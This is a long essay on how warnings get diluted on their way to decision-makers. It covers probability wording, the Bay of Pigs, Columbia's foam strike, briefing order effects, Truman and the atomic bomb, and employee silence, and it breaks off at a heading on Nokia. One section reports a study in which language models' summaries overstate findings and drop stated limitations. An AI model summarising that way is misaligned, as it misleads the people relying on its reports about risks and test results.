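| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the scale, some laughed, and some argued that it gave language a false precision. Kent called the last group the "poets". He conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He gave up on getting everyone to adopt the scale. Wark surveyed how people understood such terms in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents, but much disagreement elsewhere. Kesselman (2008) counted the words that US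 analysts had used over 58 years and found no consistent practice. The most common was "will", which leaves no room for doubt.

The problem Kent had discovered arose again early in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, assessed a CIA plan to land a force of Cuban exiles near the town of Trinidad in Cuba. Their paper, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, gave the plan a "fair chance of ultimate success". According to Peter Wyden's *Bay of Pigs* (1979), Brigadier General David Gray, who worked on the assessment, had in mind odds of about 30 to 70, but the paper gave no figure. In the usual telling, President Kennedy and his advisers took the phrase as mild approval.

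The Chiefs also warned in the paper that success would require a sizeable uprising or further troops, and that they knew the exiles' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports. They wanted officers to check this independently. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* adds that the "fair chance" applied only if significant local support appeared within two days. Anyone who remembered "fair chance" but forgot that condition would have thought the forecast more hopeful than it was.

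It is less clear that a number would have prevented the disaster. Gray's 30% was for a landing at Trinidad, but Kennedy had changed the plan by April, when the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs. Nobody knows what odds he would have accepted. The figure would also have meant little because of a larger misunderstanding about what would happen if the landing failed. According to the historian Piero Gleijeses, cited in the CIA's account of its internal inquiry, the White House believed the exiles could escape into the countryside and fight on as guerrillas, while the CIA expected Kennedy to send in American forces.

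Vague wording also protects the people who write it. According to a College of Wooster archive page, a later narrative by General Lyman Lemnitzer, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs, emphasised that the Chiefs never explicitly predicted success. That was true, but if the invasion had worked, they could just as easily have claimed credit for having said it had a "fair chance".

Wintle, Fraser, Wills and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested a simple remedy on 924 people, who read statements containing official US intelligence terms for probability. Each term has a set numerical range. When the ranges weren't shown, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. When the range appeared in brackets beside the term, they matched 66% of the time. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note made little difference.

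Brackets would also help an executive deciding whether to release a model, but Kent's five terms are too coarse for that decision. If her threshold were a 2% chance of a serious flaw, she would release a model with a 1.5% chance and hold back one with a 5.7% chance, but Kent's term for both would probably be "almost certainly not". Scales like Kent's suit questions where the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, while decisions about rare disasters depend on small differences near 0%.

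### The foam strike on Columbia

On January 16, 2003, 81.7 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its external fuel tank. The piece was about two feet long and, according to NASA (2013), hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant material, formed the front edge of the wing, and ceramic tiles covered the underside. The foam made a hole in the front edge, which was the physical cause of the loss, according to Spaceflight Now's copy of the accident report. On February 1, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

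Engineers who review launch films spotted the strike the next day. They had no clear view of the impact from any camera, and they had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. The contractor's engineers classed it as "out-of-family" (outside previous experience), and NASA's rules required a careful examination of any such event. Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the company that ran the shuttle for NASA, formed a Debris Assessment Team.

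Managers were already less worried about the foam. At the review before the previous flight, officials had insisted on calling foam loss an "accepted risk" because the danger was not zero. By January, people working on Columbia were treating that review as a finding that foam did not endanger the shuttle and crew, or in NASA's terms, was not a "safety-of-flight issue". The Board pointed out that people who argued otherwise would be contradicting NASA's most rigorous review, in which many of them had taken part.

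### Three requests for pictures

The US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and engineers asked for pictures three times. The Board's day-by-day account, which Spaceflight Now republished, describes what happened to each request.

1. On January 17 Bob Page, who led the film reviewers, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center.
2. On January 21 Bob White of United Space Alliance, prompted by worried employees, asked Lambert Austin, a manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston.
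3. The same day the Debris Assessment Team had its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, send a request to his superior in the engineering directorate.

On the morning of January 22, Hale telephoned a military representative, who began arranging for pictures. Austin told Linda Ham about the request. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the group in charge of the flight. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

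The three requests took different routes but all lapsed at the same point. A second channel therefore protects a warning only if it leads to somebody else. Ham's question had also changed the issue from whether the engineers needed pictures to whether there was a requirement for them. Because Rocha had gone through his own directorate and not the flight's chain of command, managers saw his request as something engineers would like to have. A United Space Alliance manager told the team that it would get pictures only for a "mandatory need". Its members thought the need was obvious, but they could not prove that the damage was dangerous without the pictures. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

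Ham had a further reason for refusing. According to notes that the Board obtained, she said that even if NASA saw something, it could do nothing about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that taking the pictures costs 1 unit in lost experiments, that losing the crew costs 1,000, and that a rescue would work one time in four. Pictures that would reveal a fatal hole are then worth taking if the probability of one, *p*, satisfies

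*p* × 1/4 × 1,000 > 1, or *p* > 0.4%

If a rescue would work only one time in a hundred, the probability has to exceed 10%. If no rescue is possible, no probability is high enough, and the engineers' doubts could not have changed Ham's decision even if she had heard them all. But she had not asked anyone to find out whether a rescue was possible. NASA studied the question for the Board after the accident and concluded that sending the shuttle Atlantis to fetch the crew would have been challenging but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

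### From forty minutes to nothing

While the requests were lapsing, the team estimated the damage with a Boeing model called Crater, which predicts how deep debris will dig into a tile. Boeing had calibrated it on pieces of about three cubic inches. The team estimated the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large, though the Board later settled on about 400 times. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because the model had overpredicted damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. For the front edge, they used a similar formula that Boeing had calibrated with ice. It predicted that debris would get through at angles above 15 degrees, and one scenario had the foam hitting at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that the foam would not get through because it is lighter than ice.

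They presented these results on the morning of January 24 to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the flight. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. Within a few hours, there were four versions of the analysis.

| Version | What remained of the doubts |
|---|---|
| 7 am, 40-minute briefing with slides | Nobody knows where the foam hit, and the model is far outside its tested range |
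| 8 am, McCormack's three-minute spoken summary to Ham's team | There is "a lot of uncertainty" about the size, place and angle of the impact |
| 8:59 am, log entry | No safety-of-flight issue appears to exist, but tile repairs are likely |
| Official minutes of the 8 am meeting | No mention of the foam |

McCormack did mention uncertainty, and he said that the foam might have removed a whole tile, but he left out the reason to distrust the calculation. Ham then restated his answer several times, each time more definitely. She asked whether "no burn-through" meant no catastrophic damage and some tiles to replace, then whether this was a "turnaround issue only", meaning repairs between flights. McCormack said "Right". When people on the telephone line complained that they could not hear, she told them it was "more of a turnaround issue" and asked for questions.

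The transcript contains shortening and softening, but reclassifying had the clearest effect. On January 29, William Readdy, a senior official at NASA headquarters, discussed a new offer of military pictures. Because Ham's team had concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue, he agreed to accept the offer only at low priority, and the military took no pictures.

Favourable findings also reached more people than unfavourable ones. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley centre, worried that heat might burst the tyres and arranged simulated landings with two of them flat. He sent the favourable results to a wide group of engineers, including Rocha, but shared the worst scenario only with his own managers and a few selected colleagues.

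### How much blame does the slide deserve?

One slide from the 7 am briefing was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces, but this appeared at the very bottom of the slide, as "1920cu in vs 3 cu in". Edward Tufte, who had also criticised the Challenger charts, analysed the slide for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. He counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", ranging in meaning from a detectable effect in a test to damage that kills everyone. He suggested that an honest title would have stated that the models were irrelevant. The Board agreed that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at stake, and criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers.

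The communication specialist Jean-luc Doumont objected, in *Slides Are Not All Evil* (2005), that Tufte treats slides as documents when they are meant to accompany a talk. In this case the speakers did stress the uncertainties aloud. Tufte's partial answer is that NASA staff also emailed these slides to readers who had no speaker to explain them.

A harder objection to answer is that Ham ended the requests for pictures two days before anyone presented the slide, and McCormack did not show it to Ham's team. The slide was also about damage to tiles, but the fatal hole was in the front edge of the wing. The engineers who made it had concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, so even a perfect slide would only have made a mistaken conclusion clearer. On January 27 a manager asked several engineers whether they agreed with that conclusion, and they all said yes, although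 most still wanted pictures.

It would also have shown how little evidence supported that conclusion, which is the information that uncertainty absorption removes. If the title had been something like "Foam is 640 times larger than anything we have tested", McCormack might have repeated that fact an hour later, when there was still a week to ask for pictures again. So the slide probably deprived NASA of a chance to reopen the question, but the slide did not close it. A finding in Spaceflight Now's copy of the report places the failure in the analysis itself, because the information available during the flight was enough to work out what the foam had done.

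### Summaries written by AI models

Language models can now summarise reports, and they can distort them even without a career incentive to do so. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. It looked for claims broader than the evidence, as when "the drug reduced symptoms in the patients studied" becomes "the drug reduces symptoms".

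Most of the models overgeneralised even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking a model to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the chance of an overgeneralised conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for those by human writers. This is a ratio of odds rather than frequencies, so if the human writers overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 55%.

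In a company, the same habit would turn "the safeguard held in 18 of 20 attempts on the March version" into "the safeguard holds". The shorter version omits the two failures and the fact that nobody has tested the April version. If managers at the next level give it to another model, that model can't restore what the first model removed.

The study covered published science, not internal safety reports, and its human summaries came from people who write them for publication and are probably more careful than a manager fitting a report onto one slide. The models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released several generations of successors, so the percentages should not be applied to the systems companies use in late 2026. But newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, which is a reason not to assume that later models have solved the problem. A company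 could easily check its own model by having it summarise old test reports and asking the testers to count how many of the limitations they stated appear in the summaries.

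## Sequencing: how the order and timing of briefings change a decision

Even when a chief executive receives every test result in full, sequencing can change her decision in three ways. The same results can lead her to a higher or lower estimate of the risk, depending on whether the good or bad ones came last. Her staff can limit her choice by offering "release" and "cancel" but not "repair first". And she may learn a fact after she has committed herself, when acting on it is harder than it would have been a week earlier.

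### The belief-adjustment model

*Order Effects in Belief Updating* (Hogarth and Einhorn, 1992) describes how the order of evidence can change people's estimates, which would not happen if they followed Bayes' rule.

Their model treats a belief as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Each new item of evidence has a strength, also from 0 to 1, and counts either for or against the belief. Evidence for the belief closes part of the gap between its current value and 1, and evidence against it subtracts part of that value.

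After good news: new belief = old belief + *b* × strength × (1 − old belief)

After bad news: new belief = old belief − *a* × strength × old belief

Here *b* and *a* measure how sensitive the person is to good and bad news, and 1 means full sensitivity.

Suppose a fully sensitive executive starts with a belief of 0.5 that a model is safe, then hears one favourable and one unfavourable item, each of strength 0.5. If the good news comes first, it closes half the distance to 1 and raises her belief to 0.75, and the bad news then halves it to 0.375. If the bad news comes first, it halves her belief to 0.25, and the good news then closes half the distance to 1, raising it to 0.625.

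| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news first | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Bad news first | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

By Bayes' rule, she should end at 0.5 in either order, because an item that moves her from 0.5 to 0.75 triples the odds and an equally strong item against divides them by three. In the model, the second item moves her too far because its effect depends on her belief after the first. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same piece of bad news lowers a belief more when that belief is higher.

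At full sensitivity, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by the product of the two items' strengths (here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), whatever the starting belief. Two strong items that conflict therefore produce a large order effect, while two items that point the same way produce none. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this second prediction to auditors, who weigh evidence piece by piece.

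Both 0.375 and 0.625 are far below the 98% confidence that an executive with a 2% threshold needs, so the order in this example would not change her decision. When her confidence is near the threshold, a much smaller effect is enough. Suppose she starts at exactly 98% and hears a favourable item of strength 0.5 and an unfavourable one of strength 0.02. If she hears the favourable item last, she puts the chance of a flaw at just under 2% and releases the model. In the reverse order, she puts it at about 3% and holds the model back. A team that wanted a release would therefore present its favourable results last.

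### When the last item wins, and when the first does

The worked example shows a *recency effect*, in which the last item has the most influence, rather than a *primacy effect*, in which the first item does. Hogarth and Einhorn distinguished between people who revise their estimate after every item and people who judge once after hearing everything. *The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) reports their finding that revising step by step can produce recency, while judging once can produce primacy. Recency is also more common in complex tasks.

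*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that people gave more weight to later evidence when the evidence conflicted. This recency effect was larger when the conflicting items differed more in value, as the model predicts, and it persisted despite training meant to help people understand the task.

How people react to the latest item also depends on whether they can explain it away. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes simulator research in which experienced Patriot air defence missile crews reached different conclusions when they received the same information in a different order. They gave more weight to the earlier items if they could explain away the most recent one, and more weight to the most recent one if they could not. An executive who has spent three days hearing that a model is sound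 will have plenty of ways to explain away a bad result on the fourth.

Some researchers expect the opposite pattern from Hogarth and Einhorn. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite work arguing that people tend towards primacy when they form impressions as information arrives, and towards recency when they judge later from memory. *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians* also predicts that primacy will dominate when politicians rank issues, because the first assessment becomes an anchor. The two accounts may describe different situations. Someone who must state a new number after each item has to respond to that item, while someone forming an impression without reporting it can fit later items into that impression.

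Many people show no order effect. In an experiment in Sarnoff's *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (2025), participants guessed which of two states was true and revised their estimate after each of four signals. Only a quarter to a third were sensitive to the order, and their estimates were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the one conflicting signal came last. A company cannot know in advance whether its chief executive is sensitive to order, and averages across participants are a poor guide to one person's decision.

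Asking for an interim opinion can affect later judgments. White and colleagues surveyed 868 people across 84 organisations and found that rating one item, rather than only reading it, made people's ratings of the next, contrasting item more extreme. An executive whose staff ask "are you comfortable so far?" after each briefing might therefore react more sharply to the next one.

### One source on many mornings

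Repeating a claim in briefings over several days can make it seem better corroborated than it is. In March 2005 the Silberman-Robb commission reported on why American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. It judged that the President's Daily Brief had been more alarmist and less nuanced than the longer 2002 intelligence estimate. It said the brief's striking headlines and "drumbeat of repetition" gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

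Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories for biological weapons came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report like the defector's is twice as common when the claim is true as when it is false. One report raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If the reader sees the same report on four mornings and takes each item for a separate source, they will double the odds four times, to 16 to 4, or 80%. The probability should still be 33%, because the last three items repeated the same evidence.

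People make this mistake even when they can see that the source is the same. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity* (2007), Weaver, Garcia, Schwarz and Miller found that people thought an opinion was more widespread in a group when one member stated it three times than when that member stated it once. A daily briefing makes the mistake easier because it may protect sources by describing them in general terms, so the reader cannot tell whether Tuesday's "defector" is the same man as Friday's.

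The Silberman–Robb commission also found that doubts about a report did not always reach the senior officials who had read the original. These officials could therefore see a false claim several times without ever seeing its correction. It is unclear whether any of this changed the decision to invade, because the briefs stayed secret and the commission's mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence.

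### Who chooses the options

An adviser who controls the list of options can influence a decision without changing the evidence. Henry Kissinger, a former national security adviser and secretary of state, joked in *White House Years* (1979) that officials would offer a president three choices (nuclear war, present policy and surrender) so that he would pick the middle one.

Leaving out an option can do as much harm as leaving out a fact. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 1.5%, just below the executive's 2% threshold. Releasing the model is worth 0.25 units on average and cancelling it is worth nothing, so she releases it. But two weeks of repairs would take 0.1 units off the value of releasing and cut the chance of a flaw to 0.5%, so repairing first would be worth 0.65 units on average. She chose the better of the two options she was given, but lost an average of 0.4 units because nobody mentioned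 the third.

The order of the options matters most in a group that votes on them in pairs. Imagine three directors with these preferences.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full release | Limited release | Hold back |
| B | Limited release | Hold back | Full release |
| C | Hold back | Full release | Limited release |

Two of the three directors prefer full release to limited release, two prefer limited release to holding back, and two prefer holding back to full release. If the chair starts with a vote between full and limited release, full release wins and then loses to holding back. If she starts with limited release and holding back, limited release wins and then loses to full release. If the directors vote sincerely, the option she leaves out of the first vote always wins.

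Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried using an agenda to influence a decision by their own flying club. As they recount in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977), they designed the agenda for the meeting at which the club chose its new aircraft, and the members voted for the fleet they wanted. An agenda can have this much power only when members disagree in a particular pattern. If one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, it wins in any order, as long as it is on the agenda.

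### Facts that arrive after commitment

The tester's finding that put the chance of a flaw at 5.7% would have stopped the release on Monday. By Thursday the executive has promised the model to customers, and cancelling would now lose 2 units. Releasing the model is better than cancelling as long as

1 − 50*p* > −2, or *p* < 6%

The finding no longer crosses her threshold, so she releases the model. The release loses about 1.9 units on average, a loss she would have avoided on Monday. She has reasoned correctly both times. Anyone who held the finding back for three days would have obtained the release and could still truthfully claim to have reported everything.

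People also tend to carry projects further than the costs justify. In Barry Staw's experiment *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), some business students chose which part of a company should receive research money, while others inherited that choice from someone else. They then learned how that part had performed. When it had done badly, the students who had made the choice gave it more additional money than those who had inherited it. Bad news may therefore have the least effect on the person who approved the project.

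### Truman's first briefing on the bomb

Harry Truman became president on April 12, 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. Less than four months later, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues that Truman had badly misunderstood the plans, believing that Hiroshima was a military target and not expecting a second bomb so soon after the first.

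Truman's first full briefing came on April 25, from Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb. Stimson brought three pages on what the weapon might mean for civilisation, and Groves brought 23 pages on the project's history, the physics, the factories, the money, security, raw materials, foreign research and the plan for using the bomb. The meeting lasted at most 45 minutes. More than a decade later, Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers, though Wellerstein warns that Groves's later recollections are thoroughly self-justifying.

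The committee that selected targets first met on April 27, two days after this briefing. Truman therefore learned about the bomb in general before anyone had a list of target cities to show him. The targets came up later, in short conversations with Stimson that also covered other subjects.

### Kyoto or Hiroshima

The target committee wanted urban areas at least three miles across. It advised against aiming at a small, strictly military site unless a much larger area surrounded it, because the bomb might miss. By mid-May it had ranked Kyoto first and Hiroshima second.

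Stimson wanted to spare Kyoto, Japan's former capital. He told Groves so on May 30 and raised it with Truman more than once, the last time on July 24 at the Potsdam conference. Stimson wrote in his diary of that conversation that Truman emphatically agreed that destroying Kyoto might turn the Japanese towards the Russians after the war. Truman wrote the next day that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and not at women and children. He added that they were in accord and that the target would be "a purely military one".

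Hiroshima had an army base, but it was a large city, and less than a tenth of those killed or injured there were military personnel. Kyoto had war factories. According to the book review *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson exaggerated the contrast between the two cities to save Kyoto, and Truman took the exaggeration literally.

Sequencing affected the options Truman saw as well as the evidence. Stimson asked him whether to remove Kyoto from the target list, and a president who answers that question can easily feel he has settled the moral issue. There is no surviving record of anyone asking him whether the first bomb should fall on a city at all. In June a panel of four leading physicists had considered demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese and advised against it, so that option never reached him. The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb* describes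 Truman's assent to the target list as "deciding without actually choosing".

### From "purely a military base" to "a military base"

The speech Truman broadcast on the evening of August 9 went through at least five drafts, which survive in the papers of his speechwriter Samuel Rosenman.

| Version | What it tells listeners about Hiroshima |
|---|---|
| First draft, probably from before the attack | Nothing, but someone has added a handwritten note about explaining why the US bombed it |
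| Second draft | It is "purely a military base", and the US chose it to spare women, children and innocent civilians |
| Fifth draft, from August 8 or later | It is still purely military, and a new passage justifies building and using the bomb |
| Broadcast on August 9 | It is "a military base", and the US wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible" |

On the morning of August 8, Stimson had shown Truman a photograph of the destruction. Wellerstein infers that the wording changed because Truman learned then that Hiroshima was a city. But several people worked on the drafts, and newspapers were already reporting enormous casualties, so a competent speechwriter would have deleted "purely" by August 9 regardless of what Truman had believed the week before. Truman's diary entry is better evidence, because he wrote it before the attack, when he had no casualties to explain.

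### How many bombs?

On July 24 Stimson also showed Truman a telegram with the dates on which bombs would be ready. The first "of tested type" was due about August 6, the second about August 24, and perhaps three more in September. "Tested type" meant the plutonium design that Groves's team had exploded in New Mexico on July 16. The telegram did not mention a uranium bomb, of a different and untested design, that would be ready at almost the same time as the first plutonium bomb. A quick reader would therefore expect only one bomb in early August and no more for over two weeks. Truman said he was delighted, because he now knew when to issue his public warning to Japan.

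The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, and the plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki three days later. The air force's order, dated July 25, was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so anyone who had read it would have known that a second attack needed no new decision. In an interview with Thomas, *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (2026), Wellerstein said he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman read the order. Most historians assume that he did. Stimson and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, approved the order, and Wellerstein said they would not necessarily have thought Truman needed to read it.

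Truman expected more bombs at some point, since the statement issued in his name after Hiroshima threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air", but he may not have known the date of the next one. The bomb fell on Nagasaki on the evening of August 8, Washington time, so Truman saw the photograph of Hiroshima hours before the second attack, while he could still have stopped it. If nobody had told him that the attack was imminent, he had no reason to hurry.

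On August 10 Groves told Marshall in a memo that another bomb would be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon, according to the diary of commerce secretary Henry Wallace, Truman told his cabinet that he had called a halt to the atomic attacks. Another 100,000 deaths would be too horrible, he told them, and he did not like killing "all those kids".

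### How strong is the case?

Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the July diary entry differently. In *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (1995), the historian Barton Bernstein suggested that Truman may have been deceiving himself so that he could accept killing civilians on a vast scale, which would mean that he had received the facts but avoided facing them.

On June 1 a committee advising Stimson recommended using the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. James Byrnes, Truman's representative on the committee, later recalled going straight to the White House to report this advice. On June 6 Stimson told Truman he worried that the air force might bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon would lack a fair background to show its strength. An attentive listener could have worked out that the weapon was meant for somewhere built-up and intact. Truman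 also knew that American aircraft had been burning Japanese cities for months. Wellerstein responds that the military treated the firebombing as its own business and never put it to Truman as a presidential decision.

None of this proves that Truman knew. Byrnes was writing after the war, and his account does not establish that he mentioned the workers' homes. The evidence that Truman didn't know has similar gaps. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* points out that Stimson's notes on his briefings never record him telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement given to Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. Notes can leave out what was said, but the sample announcement is harder to dismiss because it gave Truman a misleading description of a city.

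Truman probably had not grasped what the bomb would do to the people of Hiroshima. The claim that he literally thought the city was a military base is inferred from a few phrases, and Wellerstein himself, in Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, calls this only "more likely than not".

Truman's diary and his August 10 order to stop the atomic bombing suggest that, with an accurate briefing, he might have asked for a different target. But Japan had offered to surrender on the day he gave that order, so he had much less to lose by stopping. On August 14, when the war was still going on and he knew exactly what an atomic bomb did to a city, he told British visitors that he might have no alternative but to order one dropped on Tokyo.

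### The petition that stayed in a file

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition to Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless the US had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Szilard sent it through official channels to protect the secret. It reached Groves on July 25, and he forwarded it to Stimson's office on August 1, but Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Gordon Arneson, an officer in Stimson's office, recorded in 1946 that the office had seen no point in passing it to the White House, because the proper authorities had already settled the question and Truman was out of the country.

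Reading the petition might not have changed much. The Allies had published surrender terms on July 26 and Japan had rejected them, so Truman could have felt that he had met the petition's main condition. An earlier draft contained the fact he most needed, describing atomic bombs as chiefly a means of annihilating cities, but Szilard had toned the petition down to win more signatures.

### Design or habit

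Levine and Plott arranged their agenda to get the aircraft they wanted. Stimson was also steering Truman's decision when he stressed how different Kyoto was, but he was trying to save the city, and there is no sign that he meant to mislead Truman about Hiroshima.

The timing of the Nagasaki attack can be explained without any such intention. The order of July 25 left the date to commanders in the Pacific, who had planned the second attack for August 11 and brought it forward two days because they expected bad weather. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The atomic bombing of Nagasaki* (2019) summarises Wellerstein's view that the attack resulted from bureaucratic inertia, not grand strategy. Groves described Truman's overall role as noninterference, "a decision not to upset the existing plans".

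Companies also develop this kind of habit, even if nobody intends it. Testers need a finished model, so their results come in last, after the company has forecast sales and set a launch date. At every release, the executive has already made promises by the time the safety findings arrive.

Three signs suggest that a delay was deliberate: somebody departed from the usual timetable, knew what the late item contained, and stood to gain if it came too late. At least the last two were present when Groves kept the petition for a week as the bombing date approached, because he knew what it asked for and wanted the bombing to go ahead. But a general in the last weeks of a war might well leave a petition on his desk for a week without any plan, and no record explains the delay.

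## Why people withhold or soften bad news

Groves may have kept the scientists' petition for a week because he wanted the bombing to go ahead, or because he was busy. The cause is similarly unclear in most cases where a warning doesn't reach the person who needs it. This matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, a promise not to punish anyone won't help if nobody knew enough to be worried.

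There are four main explanations. People may dislike delivering bad news, even to someone who can't hurt them. They may fear what a superior will do. They may want a different decision from the one the superior would make. Or the knowledge may be so scattered that nobody has a warning to give. Under each explanation, the news would get through in different conditions.

| Explanation | The news should get through if | The news should still get lost if |
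|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to carry bad news | Somebody else delivers it | The messenger is perfectly safe |
| Fear of punishment | The messenger is anonymous or does not need the job | The superior is kind but has a frightening reputation |
| Different interests | The messenger gains nothing from the decision | The messenger is anonymous and unafraid |
| Divided knowledge | Someone puts the pieces side by side | Everyone is unafraid and wants the same outcome |

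It also helps to check what other information didn't reach the decision-makers. If the cause was that knowledge was divided among different people, good news should have been lost as well as bad. The other explanations mainly predict the loss of news that someone would rather not give or hear.

### The mum effect

The *mum effect* is people's tendency to be more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news. Psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970, after "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their experiment, participants learned of a telephone message asking another participant to call home about some good or bad news. They were more willing to tell him which kind of news it was when it was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude other reasons for silence, such as an earlier quarrel, a working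 relationship or an obvious punishment for the messenger.

People hold back bad news even from strangers they will never meet and who cannot punish them. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders were more likely to return cards with good news for the recipient than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

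Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result and that the friend then asked about it in person, by text or by email. On a scale from 1 to 7, their reluctance to share the result averaged 5.4 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Reluctance was about the same for all three ways of asking, which counts against the idea that people mainly worry about how they will look face to face. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much more strongly than fear of blame did.

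That last result is weaker than it looks, because the analysis included students with good news. They had no reason to fear upsetting anyone or to hold back, so the two measures would have been correlated anyway. A friend is also a poor stand-in for a boss. In a company, the mum effect probably combines with fear. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, cite earlier evidence, which they call inconsistent, that subordinates filtered reports most when they were ambitious and distrusted their superior.

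### Organisational silence

Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that withholding information can spread through a whole organisation. In their model, employees come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless by watching and talking to colleagues. A newcomer can therefore learn to keep quiet without ever having tried to speak up. The article proposes this theory but does not test it.

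Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for an MBA. Thirty-four (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. Most gave several reasons for their silence.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Being too junior or inexperienced | 32.5% |
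| Being labelled a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Losing the job, a promotion or something similar | 22.5% |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

Formal punishment is low on the list. A company could guarantee that nobody would lose their job for raising a concern, and employees could still worry that their colleagues wouldn't want to work with them. The employees who thought speaking up was pointless didn't describe fear, and those who wanted to spare someone else seem more like Dibble's students.

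Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. If ten people all learned to keep quiet from one colleague's bad experience, their silence should reassure an executive little more than one person's silence would, though she may treat it as ten separate reassurances.

The 85% figure does not show how often people keep quiet, because a single occasion was enough to count. The interviews also did not compare these silences with occasions when the same people spoke up, which would have shown better what made the difference. The topic people most often felt unable to raise was the competence of a colleague or boss, and few of the examples concerned anything physically dangerous. However, a larger survey also suggests that reluctance to speak up is common. According to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a magazine survey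 of 845 line managers found that only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

### Fear at Nokia

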